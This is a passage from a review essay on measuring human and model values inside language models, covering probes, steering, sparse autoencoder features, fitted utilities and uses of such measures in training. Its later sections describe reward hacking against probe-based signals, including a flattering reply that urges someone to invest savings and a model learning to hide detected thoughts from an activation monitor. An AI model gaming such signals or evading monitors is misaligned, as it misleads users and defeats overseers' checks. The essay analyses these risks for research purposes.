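*BACH-V* does not use Moral Foundations Theory, and it tests a stricter kind of generalisation. Its ten values include equality, courage and curiosity, as well as rest and satiety. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. The researchers collected short discussions of these sentences, and GPT-4o scored every word in them from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The researchers trained probes to predict these scores, then applied the probes to stories and to the reasoning behind decisions.

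In all six models, the probe for a value gave higher scores to stories about that value than to stories about other values. In one story from the paper, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, which illustrates curiosity without using the word. Three other language models also rated the stories, and their ratings agreed well with the probes' scores.

This result is encouraging because the instructions to GPT-4o could easily have produced probes that only detect a word. Every relevant sentence had to contain the name of the value, while the unrelated sentences were about things like the scent of wildflowers in a park. A probe that had learned only the word "curiosity" would fail on the diary. But GPT-4o also wrote many of the stories, and the outside judges were language models, so the test shows agreement among models about what curiosity looks like. Human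 ratings of the same stories would be a cheap and important addition.

Steering models by adding a value's direction made them more likely to say that a story was relevant to the value and to choose the option that fitted it, but had no clear effect on their judgements of abstract descriptions. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. Another possible explanation is that they removed stories about which the model was already nearly certain, but kept abstract descriptions of that kind. Nearly certain answers are hard to change, since a push that raises a probability from 50% to 73% would raise one of 99% only to about 99.6%.

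### Comparisons with the brain

In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues scanned the brains of 64 people while they judged moral vignettes and breaches of ordinary social norms. All the foundations activated a common set of areas, including some that people use to think about other minds, but each also produced its own pattern across the cortex. The directions in the OLMo models are similarly distinct but share a component. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) found that violations of purity and acts of harm involve different brain regions, so Sanctity may be separate from the other foundations in people as well.

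*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025) directly compares models with brain scans using representational similarity analysis. The researchers list how differently a model represents each pair of items, make the same list from the brain scans, and correlate the two lists. The correlation measures representational alignment, which is how closely the model and the brain match in which items they represent as similar. The middle layers of several models aligned best with the posterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain towards the back.

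The same study reports a moral hierarchy in the models that fits Moral Foundations Theory. This finding conflicts with the other two. The choice of models or items could explain the conflict. The choice of measure could too, because a hierarchy may fit the theory in some respects, such as the closeness of Loyalty and Authority, but not in others.

A match between a model's representations and brain activity is limited evidence about values. Two vignettes about bodily fluids will be represented similarly in both the model and the brain because they share a subject. Controlling for the vignettes' subject and wording would show how much of the match could be due to morality.

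Karami and colleagues also found that the middle layers predict how wrong people judge the acts to be, which comes closer to measuring values. But if people rate cruelty as worse than disrespect on average, recognising the topic is enough to predict some of the ratings. A harder test is whether the activations can rank acts within one foundation, for instance by rating laughing at an amputee as worse than laughing at a bad haircut.

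### Topics and priorities

All these probes and directions detect what a text is about. A post that praises a whistleblower and a post that calls the same person a traitor are both about loyalty, so a good Loyalty direction should score both highly, without showing which writer approves. In Yu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 recorded whether each feature concerned virtue or vice, but the published tables leave that out. The probes in *BACH-V* also measure relevance, so a speech against equality could get a high score for equality.

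Even a direction that captured approval would not show how much a concern matters when it conflicts with another. The most relevant data come from Reblitz-Richardson's probes for 300 dilemmas that set one foundation against another. In one dilemma, between Care and Authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. About 12% of a typical dilemma direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for foundations that weren't involved, and the two contributed almost equally. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as the model holding both claims in tension before choosing. But the probes were trained only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, and Care and Authority are equally useful for that whichever of them most people would put first.

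The number of moral features in a model doesn't show its priorities. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons that an interpretability tool identified as active on 54 moral prompts. About 5% of those neurons had labels related to ethics. The researchers point out that a small share doesn't mean ethics plays a small part in the answer, and that a neuron can be very active without affecting the verdict.

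People reveal their priorities when they have to give something up, so Zheng and colleagues had people and models rank moral statements against one another instead of rating each separately. A study of activations could examine the same kind of trade-off using the case of the nurse. Researchers would ask several hundred people whether the nurse did right, vary how much pain the patient is in and how important the rule is, and train a probe to predict the share who say yes. If the probe also worked on conflicts between loyalty and honesty that were absent from its training data, it would have learned something about how people weigh their values.

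## Is a value feature about people or about the model?

Even if a probe predicted how people judge the nurse, it might be reading the model's record of what people think, something the model uses to make its own decisions, or just the word "agony". The same uncertainty applies to every direction and feature described so far.

### Four readings of one feature

A researcher might label a sparse autoencoder feature "cruelty" because it responds strongly to descriptions of bullfights, dogfights and children pulling the legs off crabs. The feature could be doing any of at least four things.

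| Reading | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It marks the topic | Compare a rave review, an angry letter and a vet's report about the same bullfight | All three score about the same |
| It predicts what a writer would say | Let a bullfighting fan and an animal rights campaigner begin describing the same fight, and stop before either gives an opinion | The campaigner's text scores higher |
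| It records what most people think | Score practices that cause similar suffering but that the public condemns to different degrees | The scores follow a survey |
| It drives the model's own choices | Set the feature to zero while the model plans an office trip to Seville, with a choice of cheap bullfight tickets or a dearer flamenco show | The model books the bullfight more often, but its predictions of survey answers don't change |

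The hardest part is telling writers' opinions from public opinion. If a text gives no clue about its author, a model's best prediction is someone typical of the people who write on the subject. The most useful cases are therefore ones where writers and the public disagree. For example, if most people accept eating meat but most essays on its ethics condemn it, a feature score that matches the essays is evidence that the feature tracks writers' opinions.

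One feature can also fit several of these descriptions. For example, a model might decide what to book by predicting what a considerate person would say. Removing the feature would then change both the booking and the predictions.

### Does the probe do the work?

Activations nearly always reveal which word a model is reading. A powerful enough probe could therefore memorise a list of cruel words, and its accuracy would tell us nothing about how the model represents cruelty. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe on those. A probe can only get random labels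 right by memorising them, so the researchers defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

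*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a model encodes a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had objected that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best possible probe for that task simply memorises each word's label. High selectivity therefore rules out only one of the ways a probe can score well when the model doesn't encode the property.

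Researchers can design controls for the other ways a probe can score well without detecting what it is meant to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes that could have scored well just by detecting where in a chain of reasoning an activation came from. The researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 of their main probes beat versions trained on the shuffled labels. A cruelty probe needs the same kind of control for topic. A researcher could shuffle the labels "approves" and "condemns" among texts about bullfighting, then separately among texts about fox hunting, and so on. A probe that had learned only that most texts about bullfighting condemn it would do just as well when trained on the shuffled labels.

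Passing these tests still doesn't show that the model uses the information. To find out, researchers have to remove it from the activations and check whether the model's output changes.

### Finding somebody else's opinion

Some methods look for a direction without any labels, and these can find the wrong thing entirely. Contrast-consistent search was designed to discover what a model knows. It puts each question to the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. If these are *p*₊ and *p*₋, training minimises

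[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when the probe is certain. The idea was that few things in a model other than knowledge would meet both conditions.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can make both terms zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 when a question mentions a bull, and *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1 when it doesn't. Both terms would then always be zero, although the probe detects only whether a question mentions a bull.

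The researchers also showed that this happens in practice. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and used several unsupervised methods to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The methods worked well until the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and the methods often detected the added word instead.

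In a more realistic test, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from an expert called Alice. The methods found Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another test, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the methods had to classify a new text on which she had not commented. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted Alice's answer, and they differed from the others only in their random starting values. The other methods mostly gave the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. When the prompt states her opinion, for example, a probe could identify it by checking whether two mentions of "positive" or "negative" match.

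This matters for values because text about right and wrong is full of people's stated opinions. A model that predicts such text well probably needs to represent the views of priests, columnists and political parties, and an unsupervised search could return any of those views. The moral direction in BERT was found with principal component analysis, one of the methods that failed the banana test by picking up an irrelevant word added to the text.

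Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments. Researchers can get such labels for people's values by asking people what they value. Correct labels for a model's own values are much harder to get, because the model's answers about its values may not be accurate.

### Features that depend on a random start

A sparse autoencoder also learns without labels, and its dictionary of features depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the two features and between the directions the features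 add back.

The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features in a small model, Pythia-160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had about 131,000 features. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some unshared features have clear meanings. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in another dictionary responded to odd characters inside longer, often foreign, words. Failing to find a cruelty feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such concept. A list of features for each moral foundation might also look different if the autoencoder were retrained. Smaller dictionaries, longer training and some older designs gave more overlap, but researchers should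 still train several autoencoders and check that a feature recurs before relying on it. A direction built by subtracting one average from another avoids this particular problem because the calculation has no random start.

### What steering can show

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that labelling a feature by the passages that activate it doesn't show what the feature changes in the model's computation. They used the model's weights to predict which words each feature makes more likely. By their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models favoured a coherent group of words. They set features that did to zero in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer and model, this changed the predicted word's score more than removing a comparable feature did. A feature that responds to cruelty may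 therefore have a clear effect on what the model writes, but many features have no obvious effect on particular words.

Steering with a feature or removing it can show that the feature influences a model's output, but not that it measures people's values. Adding a cruelty direction might make a model refuse to plan a bullfight even if the direction ranks practices in an order that no population would recognise. A direction might also match surveys closely and have no effect on the model's decisions.

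In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) show how far control of a model's values can go without measuring people. Their method, ConVA, finds directions for the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and achievement. When they simply asked GPT-4o for texts that do and don't express security, the positive texts kept mentioning digital and financial matters. Of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts, 22 were not among the most frequent in the negative ones. A probe trained on these texts could easily have learned to detect mentions of computers instead of the value of security.

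The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the characters acted on the opposite value but the setting and sentence structure stayed the same. This reduced the number of unmatched words from 22 to 8, and about 100 pairs were enough to train a linear probe for each value. If the probe has weights *w* and constant *b*, it gives an activation *h* the probability sigmoid(*w · h* + *b*) of expressing the value. ConVA steers along *w* by the smallest amount that raises this probability to a chosen target *P*:

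amount = [ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) − *w · h* − *b*] / |*w*|

For example, suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.2, the target is 0.9 and |*w*| is 2. The logarithm is about 2.20 and *w · h* + *b* is about −1.39, so the amount is about 1.8.

Human readers judged that 79% to 87% of a steered Llama 2 chat model's answers put the target value first. When the researchers instead told the model to play a person who held the value, 30% to 43% of its answers did. Steering on every question lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 0.476 to 0.272. Adding a separate classifier that switched steering off for questions unrelated to the value brought the score back up to 0.455.

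These are good results for control, and the matched texts also improve measurement. But the success rates don't depend on whether people care about security.

### Spontaneous and prompted values

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares the values a model expresses spontaneously with those it expresses when told to. The researchers gave three post-trained models 26,334 real user queries, once with no instructions and once with instructions such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed each of Schwartz's ten values. For each value, the researchers subtracted the average activation for answers without it from the average for answers with it, which gave one vector for spontaneous expression and one for prompted.

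Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along the spontaneous vectors raised its scores on a six-point values questionnaire by 1.74 points on average, compared with 2.21 for the prompted vectors. When the researchers removed from each vector the part it shared with its counterpart, the increases fell to 0.47 and 1.62, so most of the spontaneous vectors' effect came from the shared part. All four figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and strength of steering.

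The part found only in the prompted vectors was similar for all ten values, so it had little to do with any particular one. Steering the model along the average of this part made it express a value more when it was instructed to hold that value and less when it was instructed not to. The part therefore seems to be largely a direction for following instructions. A researcher who builds a cruelty direction by telling a model to play a cruel person may be partly measuring instruction-following.

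The shared parts of the ten values were arranged roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts, with related values such as benevolence and universalism near each other. The match was weaker in Llama 2, where Jin and colleagues found similar directions for some values that the theory treats as opposed, such as security and self-direction. They interpret this as a conflict between the model's understanding of values and ours. The similarity might also come from something the positive texts for both values share, such as an approving tone. In either case, the arrangement is evidence about how a model relates values to one another, and a model can represent tradition as conflicting with novelty without favouring either.

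### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Researchers can find out what a model favours by making it choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes pick whichever option comes first.

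They then looked for a utility function that gives preferred outcomes higher numbers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated the utility of each outcome *x* as a bell curve with mean μₓ and variance σₓ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

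These utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Linear probes could also predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and they were more accurate in larger models. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

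Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems of their own. But they also found that the utilities of different models become more alike with scale, and suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. If so, a probe for a model's utilities may partly measure the values people express in that text. Comparing the utilities with the choices of a representative sample of people would help show how much the model has inherited from people.

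The most striking result was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers got this ratio by fitting the utility of saving *N* lives in a country as *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for both countries, *N* American lives are worth one Japanese life when

*N* = exp[(*b*_Japan − *b*_US) / *a*]

Suppose the difference between the two *b*s is 0.46. If *a* is 1, one Japanese life is worth about 1.6 American lives, but if *a* is 0.2, it is worth about ten. So a small preference between countries can produce a large ratio if the model hardly responds to the number of lives.

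*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also questions the forced choice. In its experiment, GPT-4o compared lives in different countries on a four-option scale and on the same scale with a neutral option added. The four-option scale produced a ranking of countries, as in the original study. With the neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued the lives equally. The ranking may therefore reflect how GPT-4o breaks ties. Tie-breaking would still matter if a system had to allocate scarce medicine and could not answer "neutral", but the ranking is poor evidence that GPT-4o thinks one nationality is worth ten times another.

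### Are the preferences coherent?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that real values should also extend to new cases. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer the first outcome after that outcome is improved. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. A set about a recession, for example, might run from a severe one to a mild one. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each, and counted the cases in which the model's preference never fell as the outcome improved.

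On average, 16 model configurations passed this test in only 59.5% of cases, although they reliably identified the better of two versions of the same outcome, choosing it 97.3% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54.1%. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but made one of the others worse.

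The test is very strict in that a single small dip among seven steps counts as a failure. The models' choices closely followed a rising pattern on average, so many of the failures were probably minor. The test is also too easy, because a model passes even if its preferences don't change at all as outcomes improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average preferences stayed notably flat.

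This makes it hard to compare the base and post-trained versions of GLM-4.5. The base version passed in 10.1% of cases and the post-trained version, with reasoning off, in 79.5%. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that post-training creates coherent values, because the researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to each answer instead of by counting its choices. Probabilities rarely tie exactly, so tiny dips would show up as failures. The base model followed a rising pattern slightly more closely than the post-trained one.

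Ajayi and colleagues also found less coherence on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which would make the incoherence a fact about people. This is plausible, but the study had only one set of outcomes about religion and three about personal freedom.

Newer work partly supports both sides. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, though, as its title indicates, such preferences don't always motivate behaviour. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for something, using examples involving flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility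 function fitted the answers well. A model's choices between two options can thus look orderly even when its numerical judgements do not, whether the preferences are a person's or the model's own.

### Choosing a base or a post-trained model

A base model is usually better for measuring the values of the people who wrote the text, because post-training changes the values a model expresses. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed Olmo-3-7B through its training, using 43,960 queries that each involve a choice between two of 265 values. Training on example answers raised safety-related values in the model's ranking. The next stage, which trained the model to prefer some answers to others, lowered them again, and reinforcement learning changed little.

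*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) offers some evidence that the changes from post-training affect the activations that researchers read. Copying the activations of one middle layer from a post-trained model into its base version made the base model favour answers that people had preferred. But the study used only 80 examples and one pair of very small models.

Base models pose a different problem because they have no fixed point of view. The base version of Olmo complied with harmful requests, but it was continuing a document that contained a request, so its compliance doesn't mean the writers of its training text would have approved. A researcher therefore has to vary the implied writer and check whether the scores change. If they do, the scores describe particular kinds of writer, and only a comparison with surveys can show how to combine the scores into an estimate for a population.

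The right model for predicting what an AI system will do is the exact post-trained version that people will use. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that even this model's preferences may belong to a character it plays, and finds that only some information about preferences carries over between the personas tested. A probe trained on a model's usual assistant persona therefore needs testing on others. A model that refuses often will also seem to hold certain values in the values test used on Olmo, because the answers that most strongly express those values are refusals. Among leading models, the rankings of the Claude models had a strong positive correlation with refusal, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had a strong negative one.

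| Purpose | Model | Checks, besides those for embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Measure people's values | Base | Vary the implied writer; shuffle labels within each topic; retrain any sparse autoencoder; include cases where writers and the public disagree |
| Predict an AI system's choices | Post-trained, in the version people will use | Remove the feature and see whether choices change; offer a neutral option; vary the persona and the intensity of outcomes; use questions that don't invite refusal |
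| Find out what post-training changed | Both | Use the same texts, method and layer for each, and choose the layer on separate data |

A post-trained model can also help measure people's values, since it can predict a population's survey answers when prompted. Researchers still have to check its predictions against real answers.

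## Can these measurements help an AI learn values?

The accuracy a measurement needs depends on how developers use it. Suppose a travel company has an assistant that books holidays and a probe that predicts how strongly people disapprove of things. The company could use the probe's scores as a starting guess and correct them with customers' feedback. It could use them as a training signal, rewarding the assistant for plans with low predicted disapproval. Or it could compare them with customers' ratings to find cases where the ratings don't match what people value.

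Suppose the probe wrongly scores elephant rides as harmless, though most people would object if they knew how trainers treat the animals. If the probe's scores are part of a starting guess, the error lasts until enough customers complain. If they are part of a training signal, the assistant learns to book elephant rides. If they are compared with ratings, the error takes up an afternoon of a reviewer's time.

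### A starting guess

The standard way to combine a guess with evidence is to give more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If a measurement gives a score *m* with variance *v*, and *n* people give ratings that average *y*, each with variance *s*, the combined estimate is

estimate = (*m*/*v* + *n* × *y*/*s*) / (1/*v* + *n*/*s*)

Eating meat scored -0.6 on BERT's moral direction and 0.8 in the online participants' answers. If *v* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.5, an estimate that starts at -0.6 rises to 0.1 after two ratings that average 0.8, and to about 0.67 after 20. Enough ratings therefore largely correct a bad first guess about eating meat. But people will never rate most of the things an assistant might do, so it has to infer how they would rate those things from their ratings of other actions.

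### Learning from similar actions

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) imagine a household robot that is scolded for stealing candy. The robot should infer that it mustn't steal other things either, ideally before it tries to. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar, so the researchers tested whether a learner that judges similarity more as humans do learns values faster and does less harm while learning.

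The researchers adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from the ETHICS collection, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, divorcing a wife because she doesn't clean the whole house every day, and demanding hot dogs from a Mexican restaurant. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions are, from 0 to 100. Each person rated 140 pairs, so each of the 1,225 possible pairs received more than 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated the individual actions on ten scales, with 20 people for each scale. The researchers call all ten scales human values, although the scales include how difficult an action is and how popular it would make someone.

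They then got similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models. For 16 of the models, they compared the models' vectors, and they asked the other four, all GPT models, to rate each pair's similarity. A model's representational alignment is the correlation between its similarity scores and people's.

The learning task is a multi-armed bandit, a problem like that of a gambler who has to spend coins on unfamiliar slot machines to find out which one pays best. In the experiment, each action is a machine, and its payout is people's average rating plus a little noise. On each of 1,000 turns, a simple learning program sees ten actions, picks one and receives its payout. During this stage it can only pick from 25 of the 50 actions. It then gets another 1,000 turns with the other 25 actions, but no longer learns from the payouts.

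The program predicts an action's payout from the payouts of similar actions, using one language model's similarity scores throughout. For two known actions and one new one, a simplified version of the prediction is

prediction = *c*_new × (*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *c*_old)

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the known ratings, counted from neutral, *c*_new is the new action's similarity to each known action, and *c*_old is the similarity of the known actions to each other.

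Suppose people rate stealing candy and stealing a quarter at 30 points below neutral each. If the similarity between these two actions, *c*_old, is 0.5 and stealing a bicycle has a similarity of 0.6 to both, the program predicts -24 for the bicycle. If it instead puts the bicycle's similarity to both at 0.1, it predicts -4 and may well steal the bicycle. An equally large mistake about the candy and the quarter does less damage, since setting *c*_old to 0 changes the prediction only to -36. Wynn and colleagues derive the general conclusion that a learner most needs accurate similarities between new actions and those it already knows.

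The table gives the correlation between a model's representational alignment and how well the program did with that model's similarity scores. A bad action is one that people rated below 50.

| Value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | -0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | -0.51 |
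| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | -0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | -0.19 | 0.55 | -0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | -0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | -0.20 | 0.45 | -0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | -0.12 | 0.41 | -0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | -0.18 | 0.35 | -0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | -0.15 | 0.23 | -0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | -0.17 | -0.24 | 0.22 |

Judging similarity more as people do clearly helped with new actions for nine of the ten values. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard.

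The benefit during learning was much smaller. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, programs with more humanlike similarity scores took slightly more bad actions while they learned. The researchers found that these programs took more actions just below the cutoff but far fewer that people rated near 0. That is probably a good trade, but it means the claim of safer learning depends on considering how bad the actions were as well as how many.

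The effect on speed is clearer in a simulation with invented ratings, where programs with more accurate similarity scores needed fewer turns to settle on the best action. Programs whose scores fell below a certain level of accuracy did worse than a method that treated every action as unrelated to the others.

Models with more humanlike similarity scores may also be better in other ways, so the correlations alone don't show that similarity made the difference. A further experiment addressed this by gradually blending people's similarity ratings into each model's scores, which improved the results for every model. With people's ratings alone, the program took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 turns while learning morality, compared with 594 when it judged similarity by the length of the descriptions. However, people may have rated some actions as similar partly because both are wrong, in which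 case their ratings already contained some of the moral judgements that the program had to learn.

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 had the highest representational alignment, at 0.40, followed by GPT-4o at 0.36. The task was already easy for chat models. When nine of them played it by reading a list of past payouts, most averaged less than one bad action, and representational alignment correlated with their rewards at only 0.1. A useful test for current models would need much harder actions and raters from outside the United States.

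Developers could also train a model's representations to be more like people's. According to prototype theory, people organise a concept around typical cases, so that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and robbing a bank is a better example of theft than keeping a library book. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) report that 23 models often failed to keep opposed moral categories apart or to reflect how typical each case is. They also report that training representations towards human categories made models harder to trick, while ordinary training on the same 251,334 moral annotations improved models' stated judgements more but made them easier to trick.

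### A measure as a training signal

Schramowski and colleagues' filter used BERT's moral direction only to choose among words that GPT-2 already gave a high probability. Training a model on such a measure optimizes for the score much more strongly, because it changes the model in whatever way raises the score.

Rewarding a model based on its internal representations sometimes works. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used simple probes on a model's activations to reward it for avoiding false statements. The model made fewer false statements, without side effects, and the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. But researchers can check whether these probes are still right by looking up facts, such as which war the Romans were fighting in 66 CE. To check probes for values, they would have to keep asking people.

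A measure can fail as a training signal even if it agrees well with people's judgements. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to put their savings into their brother-in-law's restaurant and attaches the accounts. The assistant considers six replies. The table gives each reply's real value to the person and its score on a measure of reply quality.

| Reply | Real value | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
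| Insults the brother-in-law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the subject | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| Lists general pros and cons | 5 | -1 | 4 |
| Asks how much the person can afford to lose | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Points out that the restaurant is losing money | 9 | -1 | 8 |
| Praises the person's loyalty and urges them to invest | 3 | +6 | 9 |

For the first five replies, the score has a correlation of 0.98 with the real value, so a researcher who tested the measure on replies like these would think it works very well. The sixth reply, which urges people to hand over their savings, gets the highest score because it has the largest error. Including it lowers the correlation only to 0.70, but an assistant that always picks the highest-scoring reply will choose it.

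This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Each score is the real value plus an error, so picking high scores selects for errors as well as for value. If value and error are independent and both follow bell curves, and the score and the value have a correlation *r*, then on average a fraction *r*² of an option's lead over the average score is real and the rest is error. With a correlation of 0.8, a reply that scores 10 points above average is really about 6.4 points better.

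In that case, picking the highest score is still a good idea, as long as the score isn't taken at face value. The restaurant example is worse because one reply has an error much larger than the normal spread of values. Such replies may be so rare that a test on a thousand ordinary examples misses them, but an AI that searches through millions of possibilities is much more likely to find one. Training can also produce new kinds of replies, and the correlation measured on old replies can't be relied on for those.

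This could happen with the kinds of feature described in earlier sections. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a scoring model out of sparse autoencoder features, so that researchers can see what raises or lowers a score. One feature associated with human approval responds to ethical themes such as privacy and respect. These themes are a reasonable sign of quality in ordinary answers, but a model trained to activate this feature could learn to add a paragraph about privacy to harmful answers, such as instructions for reading a neighbour's email.

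*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports a failure of this sort in a model that controls robots. Some of the model's features tracked the stages of a task and, in a small pilot, whether the robot succeeded. A program that chose among possible movements could easily find ones that scored much higher on these features than random ones, but the robot did not succeed more often.

Training against a probe can also make the probe less reliable. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* describes the standard worry that if developers penalise bad thoughts they detect in a model's activations, the model will learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. The post leaves open whether Goodfire's broader approach, which splits a training update into meaningful parts and applies only some of them, avoids this problem. Goodfire's result with false statements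 is encouraging, but a company that tried the same with values should keep a second measure out of training and check that it still agrees with the probe.

### Finding out what feedback rewards

Looking for faults in human feedback is the safest of the three uses, because people can examine each suspicious case before anyone changes the model. To do this, developers first need to know what the feedback rewards.

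Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out without guessing in advance. Their data consist of pairs of answers to the same request, with a record of which answer a person preferred. They computed an embedding for each answer and subtracted one from the other, then trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A language model described what each feature had in common across several pairs, such as more emojis in one answer. Finally, the researchers estimated how each feature affects the chance that answer A wins:

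*P*(A wins) = sigmoid(*a* + *b* × feature + *c* × difference in length)

The length term is there because people often prefer longer answers, and a feature could otherwise get credit just for going with length.

The method separates the preferences that a dataset *could* reveal from those it does reveal. If both answers in every pair are equally religious, nobody can learn from the votes whether people prefer religious answers. Movva and colleagues found that what a dataset could reveal depends heavily on how developers produce the answers. In one dataset, the answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In another, developers asked a single model for answers with diverse values, and these differed much more in content.

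The table shows some preferences found in three datasets. LMArena is a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. HH-RLHF is an older collection of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Community Alignment contains choices among answers meant to reflect different values.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
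| LMArena | Refuses the request | -31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay and descriptions | -14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | -14 |
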